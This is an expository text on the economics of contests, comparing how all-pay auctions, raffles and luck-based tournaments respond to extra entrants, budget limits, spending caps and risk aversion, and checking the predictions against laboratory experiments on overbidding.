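A contest in which the highest effort always wins is an all-pay auction, so called because the losers pay their bids too. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) proves that the combined spending of bidders who value the prize equally averages exactly the value of the prize, however many bidders there are. A third equal contestant raises total spending from $50 to $66.67 in a $100 raffle, but in an all-pay auction for the same prize the average total stays at $100.

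Adding bidders lowers the average highest bid. If equal bidders all use the same strategy, the highest bid for a $100 prize averages $66.67 with two bidders, $60 with three and close to $50 with very many. This matters to a sponsor who will use only the winning design. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, find that each extra place on the shortlist also lowers the highest effort when contestants' abilities are private and the organiser admits only the most able.

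When bidders differ, only the two strongest normally matter. The earlier formula for two players in such a contest gives their average total spending.

Suppose that Alan values the prize at $300, Bob at $100 and Carol at $90. Bob never bids more than $100, so Alan has no reason to either, and he picks a bid at random between zero and $100. Bob bids nothing two thirds of the time and otherwise picks a bid at random from the same range. Carol never bids. Average total spending is $66.67.

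Bob and Carol face each other on nearly equal terms if the organiser bars Alan, and together they spend $85.50 on average. This is the exclusion result from *Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993), which shows that a politician who wants as much money as possible from lobbyists may do best to exclude the one who values the favour most.

An entrant can also raise spending. If someone who values the prize at $150 joins Alan and Bob, the newcomer replaces Bob as Alan's main rival, and average spending rises from $66.67 to $112.50. A newcomer who values it at $90 changes nothing.

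*Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) shows that barring the strongest bidder makes sense only if the organiser must give the prize to the highest bidder. The organiser could instead announce that Alan, the strongest bidder, wins only if he beats every other bid by a fixed margin. With a margin just under $200, Alan adds that amount to each of his bids and wins as often as before. Average spending rises to almost $266.67, far more than the organiser would get by barring him.

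### Why the raffle is different

In a raffle, the same three people spend $81.82, of which Alan spends $59.50. Without Alan, Bob and Carol more than double their combined spending, from $22.32 to $47.37, but the total still falls. This agrees with Fang's finding that the exclusion result does not hold in a raffle.

A small outlay always buys some chance of winning a raffle, while a low bid in an all-pay auction is usually worthless, so a strong rival discourages Bob less in the raffle. The raffle can therefore attract more spending when contestants are very unequal. Mealem and Nitzan report in *Contest effort* Fang's result that, with two contestants, the raffle attracts more when one values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as the other. If Alan values it at $300 and Bob at $100, together they spend $75 in the raffle and $66.67 on average in the all-pay auction. If Alan values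 it at $150 instead, they spend $60 in the raffle and $83.33 on average in the auction.

Mealem and Nitzan also report that for any r of 2 or more, the Tullock contest has an equilibrium equivalent to that of the all-pay auction, even when luck still affects who wins.

Fang's finding is consistent with the earlier example, in which Carol joined Alan and Bob with 25-cent tickets and lowered total spending. She buys as many tickets as someone who values the prize at $400 and pays $1 each, so the number of tickets rises. Spending falls only because her tickets are cheap.

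In the all-pay auction, where Baye and colleagues use the same conversion between cost and valuation, both totals fall when Carol joins:

| Winning rule | Tickets before Carol joins | Tickets after | Spending before | Spending after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raffle | 50 | 88.9 | $50 | $37.04 |
| All-pay auction | 100 | 61 to 62.5 | $100 | $25 |

The all-pay figures are averages. Carol could guarantee a win in the auction by buying slightly more than 100 tickets for about $25, which would leave her with $75. That is also her expected payoff in equilibrium, while Alan and Bob break even, so the three of them spend $25 in total on average. There are many equilibria, and the average number of tickets bought depends on how Alan and Bob share the bidding against her.

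An organiser who wants effective effort should therefore admit Carol to a raffle but might exclude her from an all-pay auction. An economist who counts spending as waste would favour admitting her to either one.

### When luck adds to effort

In many contests, the best result wins. Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, model such contests with equally able contestants whose output is effort plus random luck. They find that the effect of adding a rival depends on the failure rate of the luck distribution.

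Engineers use this term for machines: it measures how likely a machine that has lasted until now is to break down in the next moment. Here, the amount of luck takes the place of the machine's age. Among contestants whose luck is at least x, the failure rate measures how many have luck only just above x. If f(x) is the probability density of luck and F(x) is the chance of having luck below x, the failure rate is

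h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x))

Suppose luck is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Then 20% of contestants with at least 5 units have less than 6, and half of those with at least 8 have less than 9. The failure rate rises because luck cannot exceed 10.

Suppose that F(x) = x/(1 + x), which has a heavy tail, meaning that huge strokes of luck are rare but not negligible. A third of the contestants with at least 1 unit of luck have less than 2, but only 9% of those with at least 9 have less than 10. The failure rate falls as x rises, because a contestant with at least a large amount of luck has a good chance of having much more.

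The failure rate matters because a little extra effort changes the winner only when the race is almost tied. With equal efforts, the luckiest contestant wins, so the race is almost tied when the winner's luck is only just above the runner-up's. The failure rate at the runner-up's luck measures how often this happens. If the prize is worth 1 and an effort of e costs e²/2, total effort equals the average failure rate at the runner-up's luck.

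Another rival tends to make the runner-up luckier. When the failure rate rises with luck, close finishes become more common and total effort increases. When it falls, the winner tends to be further ahead and total effort decreases. Setting total effort with two contestants at 100 gives:

| Luck | Failure rate | 2 contestants | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anything in a wide range | Rises | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
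| Exponential | Constant | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Heavy-tailed, as above | Falls | 100 | 75 | 60 | 27 |

If luck follows a distribution whose failure rate first rises and then falls, such as the log-normal, total effort can also rise and then fall as rivals join. Ryvkin and Drugov prove that a rising failure rate still guarantees that total effort increases with more rivals if the cost of effort climbs more steeply than e², and that a falling one still guarantees that it decreases if the cost climbs less steeply.

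These results are about effective effort. When costs are quadratic, the same total effort costs less if more people share it, so spending can fall even if total effort doesn't. For example, when luck is exponentially distributed, three contestants produce as much total effort as two, at two thirds of the cost.

The distribution of luck also matters when contestants don't know how many rivals they face. If there are always at least two contestants, this uncertainty lowers total effort in a raffle and raises it when luck follows the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, compared with a contest where everyone knows the number of contestants and it equals the average.

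### Breakthroughs and the role of effort

Inventions often come from a few successes among many failed attempts, and Ryvkin and Drugov note that the value of inventions has a heavy tail. They suggest that the organizer of a research race could therefore get more effort by limiting the number of entrants. But this depends on effort adding to luck, so that the same amount of work improves a brilliant idea as much as a poor one.

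Effort may instead increase the number of attempts, as in Fullerton and McAfee's research tournament. That contest works like the raffle whether or not the value of the attempts has a heavy tail, so another viable rival always increases total research. A laboratory that spends its money on more experiments is probably closer to this tournament than to one in which effort adds to luck.

Luck can also multiply effort, as Ryvkin and Drugov show it does in the Tullock contest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the logarithm of luck in the Tullock contest has a rising failure rate, even though luck itself has a heavy tail. If luck has a Pareto distribution instead, its logarithm is exponential, and their method implies that another rival leaves total effort unchanged when each unit of effort costs the same. Evidence that research occasionally produces huge breakthroughs is therefore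 not enough to predict that more rivals will reduce effort.

### When only the gap matters

Under a difference-form rule, each contestant's chance of winning depends only on the gaps between efforts. Tournaments in which luck adds to effort follow such a rule. *The shape of luck and competition in tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2019) gives a formula for the chance of winning in which efforts appear only as differences, so adding the same amount to everyone's effort doesn't change anyone's chance.

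Under Tullock's rule, a contestant who spends nothing has no chance against a rival who spends one cent. A difference-form rule can leave that contestant with almost even odds, which greatly weakens the incentive to spend small amounts. One common version gives contestant i the chance

pᵢ = exp(kxᵢ) / (exp(kx₁) + exp(kx₂) + … + exp(kxₙ))

where k measures how much a given lead helps. Suppose that k is 0.03, the prize is $100 and effort costs $1 a unit. If Alan spends $20 and Bob spends nothing, Alan's chance rises from 50% to about 65%. This adds about $15 to his expected winnings, so he would rather save the $20. In fact, another dollar can never add more than k/4 to anyone's chance, which is worth at most 75 cents here. Nobody spends anything, however many rivals there are.

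Difference-form contests don't always produce so little effort. If k is large, a small lead is almost decisive and the contest approaches an all-pay auction. If k is moderate and the cost of effort is quadratic, total effort in this version is proportional to (n − 1)/n, so it grows with the number of contestants, as in the raffle. The effect of adding a rival therefore depends on k and the cost of effort, even though the chances of winning depend only on the gaps in effort.

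### When nobody may win

Total effort can also fall under a rule that looks very much like Tullock's. Gama and Rietzke (2017), in *Robust Comparative Statics in Contests*, study equal contestants who may all fail, as firms in a patent race might. If yᵢ is contestant i's effective effort and Y is the total, its chance of winning is

pᵢ = yᵢ / (R + Y)

and the chance that nobody wins is R/(R + Y). A larger R makes failure more likely. If each further unit of effort becomes sufficiently cheaper than the last, a new rival makes the others cut back by more than the rival contributes.

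In one of their examples, the prize is worth 10 and R is 3. If all contestants behave alike, adding rivals has these effects:

| Contestants | Total effective effort | Chance that somebody wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 17.1% |
| 2 | 0.414 | 12.1% |
| 3 | 0.357 | 10.6% |
| 5 | 0.319 | 9.6% |

A single contestant works on a large enough scale to benefit from the falling cost, much as one electricity network can serve a town more cheaply than several. Rivals who split the work lose that advantage. Total spending also falls, because the contestants save more by reducing their efforts than they lose by working on a smaller scale.

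However, this example also has equilibria in which one contestant produces 0.618 units and everyone else stays out, so adding another potential rival makes no difference. The exception also requires a real possibility that nobody wins and strongly increasing returns. When returns decrease, or increase only mildly, Gama and Rietzke find that total effective effort rises with the number of contestants, as usual.

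### Choosing a rule for a race

To choose a rule, it helps to know how much another unit of effort raises the chance of winning, how often the contestant who does less still wins, and whether the prize can go unclaimed. The table shows how total effective effort is predicted to change when an equally able rival joins at least two existing contestants, assuming all contestants behave alike. The prediction for small leads is an average, and those for luck that adds to effort assume quadratic costs.

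| Feature of the race | Rule that fits | Effect of one more rival |
|---|---|---|
| Effort buys more attempts, and the best attempt wins | Tullock with r = 1 | Rises, by less each time |
| Small leads decide everything | All-pay auction | No change |
| Luck adds to effort, and huge strokes of luck are very rare | Tournament with a rising failure rate | Rises |
| Luck adds to effort, and occasional breakthroughs dwarf everything else | Tournament with a falling failure rate | Falls |
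| Only the gap matters, leads help little and each unit of effort costs the same | Difference-form rule with a small k | No change, because nobody spends |
| Everyone may fail, and working on a larger scale is much cheaper | Ratio rule with a large R | Can fall |

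## Allowing for limited budgets and risk-averse contestants

In the $100 raffle, Alan and Bob each spend $25, but they might spend less if they don't have $25 or dislike gambling with it. Economists use both reasons to explain low spending on lobbying. A new contestant usually adds more to total spending than the earlier formulas imply when budgets are tight, and less when contestants are risk-averse.

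### When contestants spend all they have

Suppose nobody in the raffle has more than $10. If five contestants each spend $10, another dollar would add $1.60 to a contestant's expected winnings. They would all like to spend more but can't, so the total stays at $50.

| Contestants | Total spending without a budget limit | Total spending with $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50.00 | $20.00 |
| 3 | $66.67 | $30.00 |
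| 5 | $80.00 | $50.00 |
| 8 | $87.50 | $80.00 |
| 9 | $88.89 | $88.89 |

With nine contestants, each wants to spend only $9.88, so the $10 limit no longer matters. Until then, each entrant adds its whole budget to total effort, because the incumbents were already spending less than they wanted to and don't cut back. The third contestant adds less than it would without the limit ($10 instead of $16.67), but each later one adds more, with the eighth adding $10 instead of $1.79.

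An entrant can even raise total spending by more than its own budget. If Alan has $10 and Bob has plenty of money, Bob spends $21.62, for a total of $31.62. Bob's best reply increases with his rivals' spending until that spending reaches $25, so if Carol joins with another $10, Bob raises his spending to $24.72. The total rises by $13.10.

Budget limits also weaken the discouragement effect. Suppose that one of five equal contestants can now buy tickets at half price. Without a budget limit, total spending falls from $80 to $64.20 because the other four cut back. If each has only $10, all five still spend their whole budgets, so total spending stays at $50 and the number of tickets rises from 50 to 60.

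Budget limits also make it easier for weak newcomers to compete. Five incumbents without budget limits would shut out anyone who pays $1.25 or more for a ticket. If each incumbent has $10 to spend, they would shut out only those who pay $2 or more.

### Splitting a fixed pool

All this assumes that entrants bring their own money. If their budgets come out of the incumbents' budgets instead, total spending may not change. Suppose the contestants share $50 to spend on the raffle, however many there are. Two contestants with $25 each spend all of it, and so do five with $10 each or ten with $5 each.

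When the combined budget is larger, entry can raise total spending until the budget is exhausted. If contestants split $80 equally, two spend a total of $50, three spend $66.67, four spend $75 and five spend the full $80, so a sixth adds nothing to the total.

A new rival therefore adds to total effort if it has a new source of funds, but it may only shift effort from the incumbents to itself if it hires their staff or buys scarce equipment (such as AI chips) that they would have used.

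### Budgets and the winning rule

Equal contestants normally spend more in an all-pay auction than in a raffle, but when their budgets are tight and equal, total spending is the same in both. If two contestants have $10 each, both bid $10 in the auction, because a lower bid would be certain to lose. Five such contestants bid $50 in total. Adding contestants therefore raises total spending in the auction too, which it doesn't do when budgets are unlimited.

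Che and Gale (1997) show in *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained* that, with unequal budgets, a less decisive contest such as the raffle can dissipate more than a more decisive one such as the auction. Suppose again that Alan has $10 and Bob has plenty. In the auction, Bob can guarantee a win by bidding slightly more than $10, so Alan bids nothing 90% of the time. Together they spend about $10 on average, compared with $31.62 in the raffle, where Alan's $10 always buys him some chance.

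Che and Gale also find that contestants tend to use up less than the whole prize even when others can enter. But they warn that spending can understate dissipation if contestants have to borrow. If raising money costs 10% of the amount raised, five contestants who together raise and spend $50 have used up $55.

A legal limit on spending works like a budget, except that contestants may have more money than they are allowed to spend. Che and Gale show in *Caps on Political Lobbying* that such a limit can increase total spending in an all-pay auction. In the earlier auction between Alan, who values the prize at $300, and Bob, who values it at $100, Bob often bid nothing and average total spending was $66.67. With a cap of $40, Alan can no longer outbid Bob, so both bid $40 and the total is $80. A cap of $25 would also bring in Carol, who values the prize at $90 and previously stayed out, and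 the three would spend $75 in total.

Che and Gale add that capping each firm's research spending could similarly raise the total and bring an innovation sooner. Caps that differ between contestants can raise effort even more, according to *Allocation Games with Caps*. If Alan alone faced a cap of just under $100, Bob could always outbid him and would no longer give up. Average total spending would then be about $133.

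This result is fragile, though. Fang proves that a cap does not raise total spending in a raffle. With the $40 cap, Alan and Bob's total in the raffle falls from $75 to $63.25, even though Bob spends more. *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment* finds that a cap also reduces spending in the auction if lobbyists can exceed it at a higher cost, for example by using less efficient channels. Matějka, Onderstal and de Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, find that a lower cap may raise spending in a particular case but always lowers the total expected beforehand.

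### Why risk aversion pulls both ways

A risk-averse person prefers a certain $50 to an even chance of $100, because an extra dollar is worth less to them when they are richer. Risk aversion can discourage spending on tickets, since each ticket bought makes losing more painful, but it can also encourage spending, since each ticket makes losing less likely.

Konrad and Schlesinger (1997), in *Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games*, find that risk aversion has no definite effect on spending that improves a contestant's chance of winning, but that it clearly reduces spending that makes the prize bigger, because a bigger prize widens the gap between winning and losing.

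The ambiguity arises partly because the effect of spending on risk depends on a contestant's current chance of winning. Spending that raises a long shot's chance from 10% to 20% makes the outcome more uncertain, while spending that raises a strong favourite's chance from 80% to 90% makes it less uncertain. Two equal contestants each have a 50% chance, where a small change in the odds barely affects uncertainty, so the effect of risk aversion on their spending depends on a subtler feature of their preferences.

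As a prudent person gets richer, the value of an extra dollar falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so its graph is convex. Treich proves in *Risk-Aversion and Prudence in Rent-Seeking Games* that risk aversion lowers effort among any number of equal contestants if they are also prudent. With two contestants, risk aversion lowers effort only if they are prudent.

*A note on the Tullock dissipation rate* (Fabella, 1992) includes the borderline case of quadratic utility. The value of an extra dollar then falls at a constant rate, so contestants are risk-averse but not strictly prudent. Two such contestants spend exactly what two risk-neutral contestants would, however large the prize.

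Past that point, risk aversion raises spending. Suppose Alan and Bob each start with $100 and get utility w − w³/120,000 from ending up with w dollars. In the raffle, each then spends about $26.87 instead of $25. These preferences are odd because they imply that someone with $200 has no use for another dollar. *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests* (Cornes and Hartley, 2008) notes that anyone whose absolute risk aversion declines with wealth is prudent. Most people probably do mind a given gamble less when they are richer, so it is sensible to assume by default that risk aversion lowers effort.

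Cornes and Hartley extend Treich's result to unequal prudent contestants, as long as none has more than a 50% chance of winning. A contest with a dominant leader may not meet this condition.

In Menegatti (2020), *Risk aversion in two-period rent-seeking games*, contestants spend in one period and learn who won in the next, and more risk aversion lowers their spending whether or not they are prudent. This timing seems to fit research better than a one-period model does, because firms pay for the work long before they know the result.

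### When losers don't pay

Risk aversion can greatly increase effort if contestants have limited liability, so that a loser ends up with the same amount however much it spent. A company that has borrowed all the money it spends might be in this position, since its lenders bear the loss. Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, find that under limited liability the more risk-averse contestant always has the better chance of winning.

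Suppose the loser ends up with nothing and the winner ends up with $100 minus its spending. Two risk-neutral contestants spend $33.33 each. If their utility is instead the square root of what they end up with, they spend $50 each. Spending here reduces only the winner's gain, and a risk-averse contestant is more willing to give up part of a large gain to lower the chance of getting nothing.

Without limited liability, Skaperdas and Gan find no general answer to who is more likely to win. In two-player contests, *Risk Aversion and Prudence in Contests* (2017) shows that a more risk-averse contestant is at a disadvantage in a certain range of cases if they are also comparatively prudent. If the contestants divide the prize in proportion to effort, they face no gamble, so risk aversion makes no difference.

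### Large contests and who stays in them

Risk aversion has a simple effect when there are very many equal contestants. Each spends very little, so another dollar costs it u′(0), the utility of one dollar at its starting wealth. If total spending is X, that dollar adds about 1/X to its chance of winning, and winning is worth u(V) − u(0). Setting the cost equal to the gain and dividing X by V gives Cornes and Hartley's formula for the dissipation ratio that the contest approaches:

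D → (u(V) − u(0)) / (V × u′(0))

D equals 1 for risk-neutral contestants and is lower for risk-averse ones. For small prizes, it agrees with the approximation D ≈ 1 − aV/2, which Hillman and Katz (1984) derived in *Risk-Averse Rent Seekers and the Social Cost of Monopoly Power*. Here a is a contestant's absolute risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as the contestant gets richer, in proportion to that value.

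The share of the prize that contestants use up therefore depends heavily on the size of the prize relative to each contestant's wealth. With logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, a very large number of contestants together spend 95% of the prize's value when it is a tenth of one contestant's wealth, 69% when it equals that wealth, and 24% when it is ten times that wealth. Risk aversion therefore does little to explain why a very large company spends little to win a favour that is small relative to its wealth.

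Absolute risk aversion may also be the same at every level of wealth. Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion*, show that the limit is then

D → (1 − e^(−aV)) / (aV)

Total spending can therefore never exceed 1/a, however large the prize. Suppose a is 0.01 per dollar, which means that a contestant would accept $38 for certain instead of an even chance of $100. Their equations give these totals for the $100 raffle:

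| Contestants | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse (a = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50.00 | $46.21 |
| 5 | $80.00 | $57.89 |
| 10 | $90.00 | $60.73 |
| Very many | $100.00 | $63.21 |

Risk aversion has little effect on total effort with two contestants but a large effect with ten. Increasing the number of contestants from two to five raises total effort by $30 if they are risk-neutral and by less than $12 if they are risk-averse.

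Lower spending by risk-averse contestants is not necessarily a saving. Allard (1999), in *Risk Aversion and the Full Costs of Rent-Seeking*, objects that studies of risk aversion count what contestants spend but ignore associated costs. Bearing risk can be such a cost. In the very large contest above, the contestants spend about $37 less than the prize is worth, but as a group they are no better off than without the contest, because the $37 only compensates them for the risk. An economist measuring waste might therefore still count the whole prize as lost, while one interested only in effort would count just what the contestants spent.

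If contestants differ in their attitudes to risk, the less risk-averse tend to drive out the rest. In the example, a contestant with a = 0.01 stops competing once total spending reaches $63.21. Three risk-neutral contestants spend $66.67, so they keep out any number of contestants like this. Cornes and Hartley prove that as the number of contestants grows, dissipation approaches the level set by the lowest risk aversion in the population. Dissipation can approach 100% even when everyone is risk-averse, if less and less risk-averse contestants keep joining.

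This requires enough risk-neutral contestants, however. If there are only two, and the rest are risk-averse enough to stay out once total spending reaches $50, the total stays at $50 no matter how many risk-averse contestants there are. As before, nobody drops out under Tullock's rule when r is below 1, so risk-averse contestants still hold down the total.

Ability can also make up for risk aversion. A risk-averse contestant with a = 0.01 who pays less than 63 cents a ticket will stay in longer than a risk-neutral one who pays $1. A large contest therefore selects for a combination of low risk aversion and high ability.

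The predictions are less reliable when risk aversion increases with wealth. Cornes and Hartley give an example with ten identical contestants and several equilibria. For a $100 prize, all ten might spend $5.63 each, or three might spend $18.40 each while seven stay out. Skaperdas and Gan found a case where adding identical contestants lowers total spending. Neither problem arises in a raffle if absolute risk aversion is constant. In experiments by Schmidt, Shupp and Walker, risk preferences alone do not explain how people play.

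### When a bigger prize matters less

Contestants may also care less about each extra dollar of the prize without caring less about each extra dollar of spending. A department competing for public money may badly need the first million and have little use for the tenth. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, study equal contestants who divide a prize in proportion to their effort. If a share of z dollars is worth v(z) to a contestant and effort costs $1 a unit, the dissipation ratio is

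D = ((n − 1)/n) × v′(V/n)

This is the raffle formula multiplied by the value of one more dollar at the share each contestant receives. Suppose two contestants value a share of z dollars at 10√z:

| Prize | Total spending | Dissipation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $7.07 | 177% |
| $25 | $17.68 | 71% |
| $100 | $35.36 | 35% |
| $400 | $70.71 | 18% |

Spending more than $7 on a $4 prize is not a mistake here, because each contestant values its $2 share at about $14. Dickson and colleagues suggest this may explain both overspending in small laboratory contests and the Tullock paradox in large political ones. They also propose measuring dissipation by the value contestants lose compared with the best possible outcome. Dissipation never exceeds 100% by that measure.

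The dissipation ratio can also rise with the prize. In *Success functions in large contests* (2024), performance is effort plus luck, and the cost of effort rises with its square. Effort is proportional to the prize, so its cost quadruples when the prize doubles. The paper concludes that contestants together spend more than the prize is worth if it is large enough. But risk-neutral contestants would then lose money on average, so this cannot be an equilibrium if they can choose to make no effort.

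### Telling the limits apart

To find out why spending is low, one can look at how it responds when the prize or the contestants' funds double. Here are the totals for five contestants in a raffle where the winner takes all:

| What limits spending | $100 prize | $200 prize | $100 prize, funds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $80.00 | $160.00 | $80.00 |
| Budgets of $10 each | $50.00 | $50.00 | $80.00 |
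| Constant risk aversion (a = 0.01) | $57.89 | $83.64 | $57.89 |
| A prize of V dollars is worth 10√V | $80.00 | $113.14 | $80.00 |

A binding budget also keeps spending flat as the stakes rise, so flat spending alone doesn't identify the cause. The clearest sign of a budget limit is that contestants have spent all their money, look for more and spend that on the contest too. If they have plenty of unused funds and spending still rises more slowly than the prize, risk aversion or diminishing marginal value of the prize is a more likely explanation. Long and Vousden (1987), in *Risk-Averse Rent Seeking with Shared Rents*, even find that sufficiently risk-averse contestants competing for uncertain shares of a rent each lobby less when the rent is larger.

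The effect of extra wealth is harder to interpret if risk aversion changes with wealth. Schroyen and Treich (2016), in *The Power of Money*, point out that both spending a dollar and winning the contest matter less to a richer contestant. They find that the net effect depends on the type of contest, so the rich do not always lobby more. A contestant who spends a little more after a windfall may therefore just mind the spending less, while one who spends all of it was probably limited by their budget.

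Contestants can have different budget limits. If Alan has $10 and Bob has more than he wants to spend, giving Alan another $10 raises total spending from $31.62 to $44.72, while giving Bob another $10 has no effect.

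## Checking the predictions against experiments and field data

Researchers rarely know how much real lobbyists or inventors spend on a contest, so most tests of these predictions come from laboratories, where people buy tickets for a small cash prize. In the first such experiment, in 1989, Edward Millner and Michael Pratt had pairs of people compete for $8. They ran it as a raffle (r = 1) and also with r = 3:

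| Decisiveness | Dissipation Millner and Pratt predicted | Correct prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| r = 3 | 150% | 97.5% to 100% | 84% |

The 150% came from the two-player formula, which fails above r = 2. Baye and colleagues calculated the correct range, which falls slightly short of 100% because participants could spend only in small steps. After also allowing for the rounding of payments to the nearest 25 cents, the prediction is about 94%, and the observed 84% is not significantly different. The experiment did not quite match the theory, in which each contestant commits to one amount, because participants could keep adding to their spending for a short time. Still, participants together spent a larger share of the prize in the more decisive contest, as the theory predicts.

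### Adding contestants in the laboratory

Lim, Matros and Turocy (2013), in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, ran raffles with groups of two, four and nine. Each of the 156 participants played ten rounds in groups of one size, against different opponents each time. In every round they received 1,200 tokens, worth $12, and could spend any number of them trying to win a prize of 1,000 tokens. One round, drawn at random, counted for payment.

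In equilibrium, each person would spend 250 tokens in a group of two, 188 in a group of four and 99 in a group of nine. The actual averages were 331, 300 and 326, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Because people in large groups spent about as much as people in small ones, total spending rose almost in proportion to the number of contestants.

In an earlier experiment, Anderson and Stafford (2003) asked people to decide what they would spend in each of six scenarios, which differed in the number of contestants and in their costs. They then played out one scenario for money. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012), in *Endogenous entry in contests*, report the results for equal contestants as percentages of equilibrium spending. Converted into dissipation ratios, they look like this beside the later experiment:

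| Contestants | Predicted | Anderson and Stafford, small prize | Anderson and Stafford, large prize | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 97% | 90% | 66% |
| 3 | 67% | 120% | 132% | – |
| 4 | 75% | 180% | 141% | 120% |
| 5 | 80% | 285% | 242% | – |
| 9 | 89% | – | – | 293% |
| 10 | 90% | 265% | 222% | – |

Total spending rises with the number of contestants in every comparison except the one between five and ten. But the size of the increase is very different from what the theory predicts, and the theory is also wrong that each added contestant raises spending by less than the one before. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the dissipation ratio rose by 27 percentage points per added contestant between two and four contestants, compared with a predicted 12.5, and by 35 points per added contestant between four and nine, compared with a predicted 2.8.

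The groups of nine spent an average total of $29.35 on a $10 prize. Against opponents spending this much, a player's best choice was to spend nothing. Players were slow to learn this, and average spending per player in groups of nine fell only from about 345 tokens in the first round to 307 in the tenth. When players in pairs changed their spending, they moved towards the best reply to their opponent's last choice 65% of the time. In groups of nine they did so 49% of the time, about as often as they would have by chance.

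The evidence on individual spending is mixed. Anderson and Stafford's participants each spent 48% of the small prize when they had one rival, 57% with four and 26% with nine. Lim and colleagues, whose own participants each saw only one group size, suggest that people respond more to the number of rivals when they have to think about several group sizes.

### What thirty experiments have in common

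Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, collected 30 raffle experiments with equal contestants. In 28 of them, people overbid, spending significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72%, and in the 28 experiments it ranged from 10% to 256%. In several experiments, the average participant lost money.

Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalysed the same data and found that each extra contestant raises the excess by about 20 percentage points. They also reprint Sheremeta's own regression. For contestants who receive as much money as the prize is worth and meet new opponents each round, its coefficients imply these averages:

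| Contestants | Excess over equilibrium | Each spends, as a share of the prize | Dissipation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 36% | 71% |
| 4 | 84% | 34% | 138% |
| 9 | 186% | 28% | 254% |

(Sheremeta gives the first excess as 22%, which does not match the coefficients.) On average, individual spending falls as contestants join, but so slowly that total spending still rises far above the value of the prize. These figures are rough because the regression has only 39 data points and gives small and large experiments equal weight. It also includes the experiment by Lim and colleagues, so it is not independent support for their result.

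Overbidding also depends on how the winner is chosen. Sheremeta reports that people overspend in all-pay auctions too, but that average effort is usually close to the prediction in tournaments decided by effort plus luck.

### Letting people choose whether to compete

Most of these experiments force everyone to take part, but Morgan and colleagues let players opt out. Their 102 students played 50 rounds in fixed groups of six, and in each round they could compete or take a safe 10 points. The prize was 50 points in some groups and 200 in others. In equilibrium, a contestant's expected profit is the prize divided by the square of the number of contestants, so two people should enter for the small prize and four for the large one. Each entrant would then expect 12.5 points, and one more entrant would push that below 10 in either case.

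In the second half of the experiment, an average of 2.5 people entered for the small prize and 3.7 for the large one. Entrants earned less than those who stayed out when the prize was small, and more when it was large. *Contests with entry fees* also reports too much entry in four of the five conditions where the theory predicts that people sometimes enter, and finds overbidding at every fee with both two and three players.

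Practice made a large difference. The dissipation ratios below follow from the percentages by which participants departed from equilibrium spending:

| Prize | Entrants | Predicted | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 2 | 50% | 136% | 71% |
| 50 points | 3 | 67% | 163% | 89% |
| 50 points | 4 | 75% | 248% | 71% |
| 200 points | 3 | 67% | 77% | 67% |
| 200 points | 4 | 75% | 89% | 77% |
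| 200 points | 5 | 80% | 110% | 57% |

In the early rounds, total spending rose with every extra entrant, as in the other experiments. By the end it was much closer to the theory, except that for each prize, total spending was lower in the most crowded contests than in slightly smaller ones. I would not read much into this, because people were not randomly assigned to crowded contests, and only about 6% of the small-prize contests in the second half had four entrants. Individual spending fell as more people entered, although for the small prize this drop was not statistically significant in the second half.

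Other evidence suggests that experience brings spending closer to equilibrium. Morgan and colleagues cite an experiment by Davis and Reilly in which groups of four spent 147% of the equilibrium amount when they were new to the game and 111% when they had played before. In the analysis by Chowdhury and Marini, the excess over equilibrium is about 45 percentage points higher in experiments with a single round. The theory is therefore probably a better guide to lobbyists who compete every year than to people in a one-time contest.

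### Why people overspend

Mistaken beliefs about rivals cannot fully explain the high spending in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. Participants spent an average of 30% to 33% of the prize in every group size. In a raffle, someone who wants to maximize average net winnings never has a reason to spend more than a quarter of the prize, whatever they believe their rivals will spend.

Overconfidence runs into the same limit. In Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, each contestant wrongly believes that its own effort counts λ times as much as it really does. If all n contestants are equally overconfident, each spends

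x = λ(n − 1)V / (λ + n − 1)²

For a $100 prize and λ = 1.5, total spending changes as follows:

| Contestants | Without overconfidence | With overconfidence (λ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 | $48 |
| 3 | $67 | $73 |
| 5 | $80 | $99 |
| 10 | $90 | $122 |

With two contestants, overconfidence lowers effort, because people who think they are well ahead see less need for another ticket. With many contestants, each still expects poor odds and overestimates how much another ticket will improve them. More overconfidence raises effort when λ is below n − 1 and lowers it when λ is above n − 1.

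Overconfidence can therefore explain why totals exceed the prize in large groups, but not why pairs overspend, because contestants in this model never spend more than a quarter of the prize each, however overconfident they are. The model also predicts that overconfidence always attracts more entrants, which does not fit the experiment by Morgan and colleagues, where too few players entered for the large prize. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris leave laboratory tests to future work.

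People may also enjoy winning. In an experiment that Sheremeta describes, groups of four competed for 30 rounds for a prize of 120 and then for a prize of zero. The instructions said plainly that participants would have to pay for any effort and would get nothing for winning. More than 40% still spent something when the prize was zero, and those who spent more had also tended to spend more when the prize was 120.

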